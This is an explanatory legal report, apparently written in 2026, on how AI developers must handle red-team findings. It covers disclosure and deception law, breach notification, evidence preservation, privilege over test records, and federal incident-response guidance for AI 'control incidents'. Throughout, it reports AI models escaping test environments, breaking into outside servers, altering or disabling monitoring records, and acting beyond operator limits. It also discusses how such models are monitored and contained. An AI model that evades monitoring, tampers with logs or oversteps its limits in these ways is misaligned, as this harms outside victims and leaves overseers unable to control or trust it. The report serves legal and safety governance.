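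Regulation FD applies only to companies with registered securities or a duty to file reports with the SEC, so Anthropic was not yet subject to it when it warned the first affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic is subject to it now, but could still send the same warnings to ordinary victims without making the information public first.

### When a finding makes a safety claim deceptive

Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The Act has no general excuse for reasonable, good-faith mistakes, unlike California's SB 53, which excuses such mistakes about catastrophic risk. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.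 Merken and Scarcella note that the agency could act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or one whose claims about safeguards prove inaccurate.

A test finding does not start a fixed reporting period here, but the company's legal exposure grows each time it repeats the claim, and a claim on a website keeps reaching new readers. The company may not have to publish the finding if it withdraws or qualifies the claim. But if customers already rely on the claim, deleting it without telling them may leave them with the same false belief.

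Reviewers therefore need to know what the company has promised as well as what the red team found. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman on 1 June, shows how a regulator compares a company's promises with evidence about its product. It quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It contrasts these statements with outside evidence, including a Center for Countering Digital Hate study in which researchers posing as teenagers typically received a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

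An assurance that a product is safe for teenagers is much easier to test and disprove than a statement about a company's mission. The Center's researchers were in effect an outside red team. If OpenAI's own testers had seen similar results before an advertisement ran, their report would also be evidence of what the company knew. That knowledge matters in Florida, where the deceptive practices law reserves civil penalties for wilful violations, including those where the company should have known better. In the press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

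Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted 100,000 misled users as 100,000 violations, the basic penalty would be $1 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.

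Most of the states' allegations concern ordinary chatbot conversations. According to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. On that theory, a badly contained test is evidence about the product's safety claims even if the model involved was unreleased. Without that theory, it is less obvious that a break-in during a test would matter to somebody choosing a chatbot.

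OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that a review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. The second statement is a factual claim about test records, so OpenAI's lawyers would have to revisit it if the review later found something comparable.

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to both companies over potential consumer protection violations. The agency had opened its investigation that summer. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Investigators can compare the two sets of documents to check whether a company was still making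 a claim after its testers had disproved it.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic's registration statement became public, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This gave investors a reason to consider a dispute over consumer claims.

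### When a test exposes personal data

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, where feasible. The 72 hours include weekends and start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, which European regulators interpret as having a reasonable degree of certainty that somebody's personal data has been compromised. The organisation does not have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the organisation to tell the people affected too, without undue delay.

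The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a red team tests a model on real user conversations and the model posts those conversations online, the developer is the controller and its 72-hour period has begun.

If the model instead copies a customer database from somebody else's server, the controller of that database is the victim. A victim cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed, so its time limit for reporting will often start when the developer warns it. If the warning mentions only "possible unauthorised access", the victim has to spend that time finding out what happened. A warning would be far more useful if it gave the date, the route in, the kinds of record and roughly how many people they concern, because the victim needs these details for its own notice. It is less clear whether the developer must also notify an authority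 because it now holds a copy of the data in its test logs.

Article 33 lets an organisation provide information in stages, as the EU's Code of Practice for AI does. A late notice must give reasons for the delay.

Merken and Scarcella report that all 50 U.S. states have breach notification laws but that there is no comprehensive federal one. The types of data covered and the deadlines vary by state, so counsel need to know where the affected people live.

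### Why a company may have to keep its test logs

American courts require a company to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects litigation. Lawyers then issue a litigation hold, which instructs staff to keep certain records and switch off any automatic deletion. A hold is urgent for test findings because a developer may routinely discard the temporary machines it runs tests on.

If a model gains access to an outsider's server, a legal claim is foreseeable from that day. It is harder to tell when the duty begins if a red team finds a dangerous capability that has not harmed anyone. An inquiry from an authority can settle the question.

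In a letter of 3 August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material. These included records of earlier intrusions, past tests of advanced hacking, staff concerns about safeguards, and material on any internal review or public statement about the July incident. The last category could include drafts of the disclosure. The attorneys general warned that failure to preserve the material could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. Six of the 15 states sued OpenAI ten weeks later, and Florida had already sued in June.

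Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic records in federal civil cases. It applies when a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the records and they cannot be replaced from another source. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. Deleting the same records on a normal schedule, before anyone had reason to expect a claim, would usually be lawful.

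A company may not have to hand over every record it preserves, since attorney–client privilege may protect some of the legal advice. Preserved records can also help the company correct its own account. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after three months, it might never have discovered the January break-in.

Preserving evidence can conflict with privacy. A victim may reasonably ask the developer to delete the customer records that its model copied, and the GDPR generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. But those records may be evidence of what the model took. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims, so a sensible compromise is to seal one copy, restrict access to it and agree with the victim on when to destroy it.

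### One break-in, several audiences

A few more facts complicate the hypothetical break-in of Monday 1 February 2027. Suppose the developer is listed on a US stock exchange and some of the copied records belong to people in Germany. The model escaped through an unknown flaw in software made by a cloud company that owns shares in the developer. The developer's website tells customers that it always tests its models in sealed networks.

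The victim needs a warning on Monday. If it receives a detailed warning at noon, it should assume that its GDPR notice is due 72 hours later, by noon on Thursday. The cloud company also needs to know about the flaw quickly so that it can fix it. But because the cloud company is a shareholder and might trade on the news, the developer should first get its express promise of confidentiality, which should take about an hour. Meanwhile, engineers stop the automatic deletion of the test logs.

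A claim on the developer's website is now wrong. The developer can remove it on Monday and save a copy of the old page as evidence, but explaining exactly how the network failed could help attackers until the flaw is fixed. If a fund manager notices the change and calls about it, investor relations staff cannot privately reveal the break-in.

If the developer concludes on Wednesday 3 February that this was a material cybersecurity incident, its filing is due on Tuesday 9 February, eight days after the victim heard. The filing can describe the break-in and its likely cost without identifying the flaw.

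Regulation FD therefore restricts what the developer can tell the fund manager and requires some care with the cloud company. It gives the developer no reason to delay warning the victim, unless the victim is a securities firm or a shareholder likely to trade. Even then, the developer could ask for a promise of confidentiality and send the warning the same day.

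## When courts let test records stay confidential

A company that preserves its test records may later have to show them to an opponent in court. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. Two rules let a company hold some documents back. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications about legal advice, and work-product protection covers documents that a company, its lawyers or its consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If the other side has a strong enough need for a document, a judge can override work-product protection but not privilege.

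Few cases have required judges to apply either rule to AI tests. The closest precedents are data breach cases in which companies hired security firms to find out how an attacker got in, then tried to withhold the firms' reports.

### Whose conversations privilege covers

The leading case on privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, learned that a foreign subsidiary had made questionable payments to government officials to win business. Its lawyers sent a questionnaire to all its foreign managers and interviewed them and other staff. The company then voluntarily reported the payments, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. A lower court had limited privilege to people senior enough to direct the company's response to its lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit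 because junior and middle-ranking employees can also get a company into legal trouble and often have the facts its lawyers need.

Privilege applied because the employees gave information to company lawyers, on their superiors' orders, so that the company could get legal advice. The information concerned their own duties, and they knew why the lawyers wanted it. Under the same conditions, a junior red-team member's conversation with counsel about what a model did during a test can be privileged.

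Lawyers may also need an expert to explain technical facts. Louis Kovel, a former tax agent who worked for a law firm, refused to tell a grand jury about his dealings with one of the firm's clients, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the sentence aside and sent the case back for more evidence. It compared an accountant who helps a lawyer to an interpreter for a client who speaks a foreign language. But it warned that lawyers cannot create privilege just by putting accountants, scientists or investigators on their payroll. If the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's, there is no privilege.

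An engineer who explains to counsel what the entries in a test log mean is acting much like an interpreter, but one who works out why a model escaped and recommends a fix is giving engineering advice, even if the report is addressed to a lawyer.

### When a document has two purposes

Lawyers may need to know what a model did so they can decide whether the company must report it, and engineers need the same information to fix the problem. US courts disagree about how important the legal purpose has to be for test records to stay confidential.

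The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *In re Grand Jury* (2021) that a communication with two purposes is privileged only if its primary purpose was legal advice. The court left open whether legal advice could be one of several primary purposes.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has a more generous test for attorney-client privilege. Kellogg Brown & Root, a military contractor, had investigated alleged fraud on its government contracts, as regulations required. A trial judge ordered it to hand over the files because it would have had to investigate even if it had wanted no legal advice. The appeals court reversed that order in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). It held that it was enough for legal advice to be "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation (quoted in WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major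 Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege*). It also held that privilege could cover the work of non-lawyers acting for in-house counsel.

The Supreme Court agreed to review the Ninth Circuit case, which gave it a chance to choose between the tests. But it dismissed the case two weeks after hearing argument, according to Debevoise's *Supreme Court Declined to Decide Scope of Attorney-Client Privilege over Dual-Purpose Communications* (2023).

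The difference could decide a dispute over a red-team finding. Suppose a memo from counsel is mainly about how to keep models off the internet during tests, but also contains serious advice on whether the company must tell New York about a break-in. A court in California could order the company to produce at least the engineering part, while a court in Washington, D.C. might let it withhold the whole memo. Counsel can avoid the problem by putting the engineering advice and the legal advice in separate memos.

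To decide whether a document is protected as work product, courts usually ask whether the company would have created substantially the same document without the prospect of a lawsuit. If so, the document is not protected, even if a lawsuit was certain when the company wrote it.

### Facts are never privileged

Privilege protects what a client and a lawyer say to each other, but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court explained that a client may not withhold a relevant fact merely because it told its lawyer that fact. An opponent can therefore ask a red-team member "Did the model enter our server on 1 February?" but not "What did you tell counsel about the test?" Nor does a test log become privileged when an engineer forwards it to a lawyer.

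A company has to prepare a witness to answer such questions on its behalf. In copyright litigation against OpenAI, a judge found that OpenAI had not properly prepared its chosen witness and that a pattern of objections had frustrated the examination, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

### Three breach reports that companies had to produce

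The bank Capital One had a standing contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to cyber incidents. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the bank and the law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant. Mandiant would do the same kinds of work but report to the lawyers. Mandiant's report went first to Debevoise and then to the bank's legal department and board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. Capital One paid Mandiant first from money it had classed as a "business critical" expense and then from its cybersecurity budget, and later relabelled the cybersecurity payments as legal expenses.

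The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued the ruling, *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, in June 2020. The judge accepted that lawsuits were likely by the time Mandiant started work. But the old and new agreements covered the same services, so Capital One could not show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the lawyers. The report's wide distribution was further evidence that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons. The judge ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs.

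Clark Hill, a law firm whose former client sued it after a 2017 hack, argued that it had run two separate investigations. It said that its usual security vendor, eSentire, had handled the business response, while its outside lawyers had hired another company, Duff & Phelps, solely to help them give legal advice. Judge Boasberg (2021), in *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC*, found little support for this account. There was no evidence that eSentire had produced findings on the cause of the attack, and the record of its work ended around the day Duff & Phelps arrived. Clark Hill had also said in its own answers in the lawsuit that its understanding of the attack came solely from its lawyers and their consultants.

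The Duff & Phelps report also went to IT staff and the FBI, and it included pages of advice on tightening security. Boasberg concluded that Clark Hill had really wanted security expertise, and he rejected both privilege and work-product protection, even though Boasberg's court has to follow the generous *Kellogg Brown & Root* test.

Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, received security alerts on 29 May 2019 and hired the law firm BakerHostetler the same day to advise on whether it had to notify anybody. The next day, the lawyers hired the security firm Kroll. The contract's stated purpose was to find out whether an intruder had compromised sensitive data and, if so, how much. Rutter's paid Kroll directly, and there was no evidence that the report went to the lawyers first. The executive who signed the contract testified that he was not contemplating lawsuits at the time. In *In re Rutter's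 Data Security Breach Litigation* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania ordered the company to produce the report within 14 days.

The same executive had declared that the report might have been unnecessary without the threat of litigation or the legal duty to notify people. In a footnote to the *Rutter's* order, the judge replied that only the threat of litigation counts toward work-product protection. On that reasoning, a developer that investigates a break-in to decide whether New York's RAISE Act requires a report cannot claim that protection for the investigation. Its communications with counsel about the question could still be privileged as legal advice.

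Some companies have kept their breach reports confidential. According to Boasberg's opinion, the retailer Target did so with one report after running a separate, non-privileged investigation into how its breach had happened. The credit agency Experian withheld its full report from its own incident response team, which suggested that the report was meant for the lawsuit rather than for fixing the problem.

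### How the reasoning applies to red-team reports

A routine red-team report has a weaker claim to protection than any of these breach reports. Developers test their models before release whether or not anyone is likely to sue. The report goes to engineers who fix the model and managers who decide whether to release it, and parts of it may appear in a published safety report. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. A company would struggle to argue that it created a document because of a possible lawsuit if a statute required it anyway.

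If a test harms an outsider, a lawsuit becomes a real prospect. But the developer also has to find out how the model got out before it can safely resume testing, so it would probably write its main report on the causes anyway. For a break-in like the hypothetical one of February 2027, the US cases suggest these results:

| Document | Could the developer withhold it in a US lawsuit? |
|---|---|
| The test log | No, because it is a routine record |
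| The red team's report on what the model did and how to fix it | Probably not, because the engineers need it anyway |
| An engineer's confidential answers to counsel's questions about the log | Probably, but not the facts in them |
| Counsel's memo on whether the developer must report to New York | Yes, if the developer keeps it confidential |
| A security firm's report on the cause, commissioned by counsel | Probably not, if it is the only full account or engineers use it for repairs |

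European law may protect the memo less if its author is an employee. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the EU's highest court refused to protect communications with in-house lawyers in a competition investigation by the European Commission. It is unsettled whether the same rule applies when the Commission's AI Office investigates a developer.

### Separate testing for legal advice

Security consultant Kip Boyle warned at a 2026 conference that copying a lawyer on routine emails does not protect them, according to TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*. In the same session, attorney David Patariu said that a company claiming privilege after its engineers have run a test will look as if it is trying to hide the documents. He recommended that companies get legal advice before testing begins.

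Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, recommend a two-track method modelled on Target's investigations. One team runs ordinary performance tests on the model, while another, directed by outside counsel, tests for specific legal risks, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates. The second team's contract should state that the purpose of its work is legal advice, and its reports should link each result to a possible liability. Only employees who need those reports should see them. If the company uses outside testers, it should hire a different firm for the legal work. The three lawyers think privilege would then probably apply, but they don't guarantee it.

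*Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the legal team might test a product. Lawyers list the areas of law that the product could break, write prompts to provoke unlawful answers, and score each answer from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical risk). AI systems then generate and score thousands more tests, and the team reports the riskiest answers to the developers to fix.

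That last step is a problem because Clark Hill's use of its report for repairs counted against the firm. Counsel can avoid this by telling the engineers only what the model did. The engineers can then reproduce the fault and document it themselves in an ordinary record, which an opponent could obtain.

Two-track testing is expensive because the company pays for two teams, and both need computing time and access to the model. The ordinary investigation also has to be good enough to run the business on, or a court may conclude, as Boasberg did, that the legal investigation was the only real one. The other side can obtain the ordinary results, so the company mainly protects its lawyers' assessment of its position.

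Capital One complained that the court's approach would push companies to give up security firms on retainer, or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The judge answered that companies could use different vendors, scopes of work or teams. That solution is reasonable for a lawsuit that will last years, but harder for a developer with 72 hours to report an incident, because a new firm would have to learn the test environment before it could explain how a model got out of it.

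A separate legal investigation does not delay a reporting deadline. The 72-hour reporting period in New York and Illinois could start when testers working for counsel learn of something reportable, even if their report is privileged.

Secrecy can also make systems less safe. Engineers who never see a restricted report may repeat the mistake it describes, and some lawyers who handle breaches have told researchers that they discourage written reports altogether. Boyle said that privilege could be especially important when a company decides not to fix a flaw, because the record could become damning evidence against the company. Outsiders also have the strongest reason to want the record in those cases.

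### What happens when a regulator gets the report

A company usually waives, or gives up, privilege if it voluntarily discloses a privileged communication to an outsider. If it gives a regulator its lawyer's memo about a break-in, someone suing over the break-in can usually demand the memo too. Some companies have asked courts to allow selective waiver, which would let them show a document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else.

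The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted selective waiver in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978) because it worried that companies would otherwise be less willing to hire independent lawyers to investigate misconduct. Most other federal appeals courts have rejected selective waiver. In *Westinghouse v. Republic of the Philippines* (1991), the Third Circuit reasoned that privilege exists to encourage clients to speak frankly to their lawyers, while selective waiver would encourage them to cooperate with the government. Courts have also thought it unfair to let a company choose which of its opponents may see a document.

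An agency's promise of confidentiality may not keep documents from private plaintiffs. Qwest, a telecommunications company, gave federal investigators more than 220,000 pages of protected documents under confidentiality agreements. In *In re Qwest* (2006), the Tenth Circuit held that private plaintiffs could obtain them too. Congress has made an exception for privileged material that banks give to their regulators. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that alone would not stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in discovery.

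Work-product protection is harder to lose. A company generally waives the protection only by disclosing the document to an adversary or making it much easier for an adversary to obtain. But many courts treat an investigating agency as an adversary.

A company that discloses one document can also lose legal protection for related ones. Eichen and colleagues warn that disclosing even a summary can put protection for the underlying material at risk, especially if the company discloses only favourable results or reveals details of counsel's analysis. For disclosures to federal agencies, Federal Rule of Evidence 502 limits this wider waiver to intentional disclosures where fairness requires a court to consider the documents together. The rule does not expressly cover a report to a state agency outside legal proceedings, such as an incident report to Cal OES.

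Eichen and colleagues conclude that it is safest to give regulators and the public nothing based on the red teaming, or as little as possible. This may be good advice for protecting privilege, but a developer that followed it after a reportable incident could break the law.

Upjohn reported its payments to the government but kept its questionnaires and interview notes confidential. A magistrate judge found that Upjohn had waived privilege, but the appeals court disagreed. An AI developer can likewise write a report for the regulator and have counsel write a separate memo. The report sets out when the incident happened, what the model did, who was harmed and what the company has done about it. The memo covers whether the law applies, how the company could defend itself and what a lawsuit might cost.

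California makes this separation harder by requiring the developer to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The developer can do so by matching facts to the statute's wording. For example, it can write that the model altered monitoring records during a test designed to measure something else, and that engineers think it could do the same in more dangerous settings. It does not have to add that counsel consider the last point arguable. Writing "our lawyers have concluded" is risky because an opponent could argue that it discloses their advice. Privileged text is less likely to get into the report if compliance staff draft it from the engineers' records.

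Cadwalader's *DC Circuit Upholds Attorney-Client Privilege Again* (2015) explains that a second ruling in the *Kellogg Brown & Root* case greatly reduced the risk that merely mentioning an internal investigation in litigation would waive privilege.

Privilege also has an exception for clients who use legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Judges have reached different results on documents about Meta's research into young users (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025; Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026).

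### Recent rulings on AI records

No US ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a developer can withhold its own safety-test records. Eichen and colleagues, writing during the Biden administration, also knew of no ruling on this question.

The closest decision, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, is slightly older and concerns tests by a developer's opponents, authors who sued for copyright infringement after prompting ChatGPT to summarise their books. Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* reports that the court let the plaintiffs withhold the tests that did not support their claims, because their lawyers' choice of prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case. The same argument could protect prompts that a developer's lawyers write for a lawsuit, but it would do little to protect a red team's scheduled tests.

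In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled against a criminal defendant who had used an AI tool on his own initiative to prepare 31 documents and had sent them to his lawyer. DLA Piper (2026) reads the decision narrowly because the defendant was not a lawyer and used a public tool that disclaimed any expectation of privacy. An engineer who asks a public chatbot to analyse a break-in and forwards the answer to the legal department would be in a similar position. The company would have a better argument for keeping the analysis confidential if counsel had asked for it and the engineer had used a private system.

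The copyright litigation against OpenAI has also produced a ruling on waiver of attorney-client privilege. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* recounts that OpenAI deleted two datasets of pirated books and gave their "non-use" as the reason. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, it claimed privilege. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over messages with its lawyers. Judge Sidney Stein overturned the order on 6 February 2026 because OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026) quotes him. A developer could cite his decision to argue that it can explain publicly why it stopped a test without having to disclose its lawyers' advice about stopping.

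The first ruling on safety tests may come from the states' lawsuits against OpenAI. Six of those states asked the company to preserve records of hacking tests and internal reviews. If the states demand those records, a judge may have to decide which are ordinary engineering files and which are legal advice.

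## What official guidance and company policies say about the order of steps

Reporting laws set deadlines, and the privilege cases affect who should write which document, but neither sets out the order of steps a company should follow once a tester has a finding. The most detailed official attempt to do so is the voluntary guidance on AI training and testing that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. Earlier that month, the White House had demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, and in September OpenAI had set itself targets for publishing certain findings within days.

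### What counts as a control incident

The guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that it applies especially to models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards, which is the case in many red-team exercises.

Its central term is "SI control incident". An event is a control incident if it meets four conditions:

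- One or more AI agents take a significant action.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed them to take it.
- The action compromises a policy, control or security measure, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator imposed that measure to define the limits of the task or to ensure human oversight.

A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it does not have to affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

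This definition is much broader than those in the state laws because it has no threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. It clearly covers the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials placed outside SB 53. It would also cover an agent that sent unauthorised messages to strangers, moved money without permission or operated a physical machine in a way its operator had not allowed.

The definition is narrow in one respect, because it excludes actions that somebody told the agent to take. If a red-team member tricks a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon, the model has followed an adversary's instructions, so the finding is not primarily a control incident. A model that shows alarming hacking skill inside a sealed practice network has also done what its operator asked. A government would plausibly want to know about both findings, but a company that used this definition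 as its only filter would send neither for review.

Anthropic's capture-the-flag break-in is harder to classify. The better reading is that the instruction to attack covered only the fictional target, since the guidance counts implicit limits as well as explicit ones. But a lawyer could argue that Anthropic had instructed the attack on the real business, because it shared the fictional target's name.

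In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent", but the guidance itself does not require real-world impact. A reviewer who relied on the press release would wrongly exclude a case in which an agent disabled its monitoring but harmed nobody.

Officials were still working out these categories in May. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, and planned separate guidance for each. The October document covers part of the second category, agents that exceed their limits, whether or not they cause harm. It leaves out misuse, so companies will have to wait for federal advice on that. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity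 incidents.

### What the ten practices cover

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study evidence<br>6. Limit the damage and stop the agent |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents restart |
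| Report | 8. Work with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Inform the public |

Under the second practice, companies should decide in advance how to recognise control incidents and near misses and how to score their severity. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so for now each company has to devise its own scale. They say severity depends partly on what the agent did without instruction and how far it affected internal or external systems. Some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents, so the score could determine how much of the guidance a company follows.

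Blair and colleagues proposed a five-point scale for legal red teaming that measures legal risk. A severity score should not do the same, because legal risk may be low even when the harm is serious, as when a model disrupts a small charity that would never sue.

Companies need some kind of score because there may be too many events for lawyers to study each one. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. At four hours each, 500 events would take one lawyer 2,000 hours, or about a year of work.

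According to Hoefer, the agencies want companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Tamper resistance is important because the model under test may alter the records. The agencies also recommend running agents on single-use machines where possible. To preserve the logs, a company that does this has to copy them somewhere safe before it destroys the machine.

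The same advice may make it harder for a company to keep its root-cause analysis confidential. A developer that adopts the federal practices agrees to write one after every serious incident, whether or not it expects a lawsuit. Opponents could cite that commitment to argue that the analysis, like Capital One's breach report, is an ordinary business record.

Johnson also reports that the agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to monitor the models under test. Chris Painter, METR's president, who testified to Congress in October, says the leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems for this because there is so much data to read. Anthropic's miscount resulted from a search by AI agents and shows one drawback of this approach.

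The last three practices concern disclosure. Hoefer notes that the agencies have created channels for developers to share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Developers should also create channels for reports from affected outsiders, which could speed up detection when a victim notices a break-in first.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing in its workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. A company can share information about a near miss with NIST without conceding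 that any law required a report, but doing so does not replace a formal report to New York or the AI Office.

The table lists disclosure last, after strengthening containment and preparing to resume work. The agencies advise companies to consult the practices continuously, so the numbering does not dictate when to take each step. Still, a company that used the table as a checklist would repair its own test environment before warning any business the model had broken into. The opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The practices are voluntary, so they give victims no right to a warning.

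Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. In a negligence lawsuit, a plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what a reasonably careful developer would have done. If a company falsely tells customers that it follows the ten practices, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

### The White House demand

Earlier in October, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving US government websites, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and fix any harm without delay. At its first formal meeting, the day before the agencies published their guidance, the task force gave Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the War Department, the job of working out how developers should report incidents to federal officials. Hoefer, who describes these events, notes that the task force is looking at a broader range of incidents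 than the guidance covers, including jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The White House could therefore want to hear about a chemical-weapon finding even if it is not a control incident.

The demand is not a law, because a task force's announcement is neither a statute nor a regulation, and the president cannot create a general duty for private companies just by stating one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. The demand could become binding if Congress passed a reporting law, if an agency issued a rule under a power it already has, or if the government wrote the duty into its contracts with developers. Michael's position in the War Department makes the last route plausible, since the department buys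 AI systems.

A general counsel would still be unwise to ignore it. The federal government buys from the leading developers and also investigates them, and a company would have trouble explaining why it kept quiet about an incident after a public demand.

"Immediately" is also ambiguous, since it could mean within the hour or as soon as the company has confirmed the basic facts. The research paper *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more precise rule, under which developers would have to tell a government agency about an incident at once, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", a document the developer would prepare before releasing a model. Developers would therefore have to report a red-team result that undermined a safety claim,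 even if the model had harmed nobody. But many results weaken some claim slightly, so the agency might receive a large number of reports.

Even an immediate report needs some checking. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the executive branch, including in a voluntary report, though an honest mistake is not a crime. A cautious first report would separate what the logs show from what engineers suspect, and would not claim that "no data was taken" before anyone had checked.

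### OpenAI's disclosure targets

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework after reports that its agents had filled a German wiki. The company had signed the EU's Code of Practice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the episode did not fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company saying it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents. OpenAI was also in contact with dozens of government agencies.

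The company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. Each case goes on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
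| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

These targets are for telling the public, and a company that waited for them before filing its legal reports would often be late. If OpenAI assigned a case to a track on Monday 1 February 2027 and counted from that day, six business days would end on Tuesday 9 February and twelve on Thursday 18 February (15 February is a federal holiday). If the event also met the state definitions, the New York and Illinois reports would be due on 4 February and the California report on 16 February.

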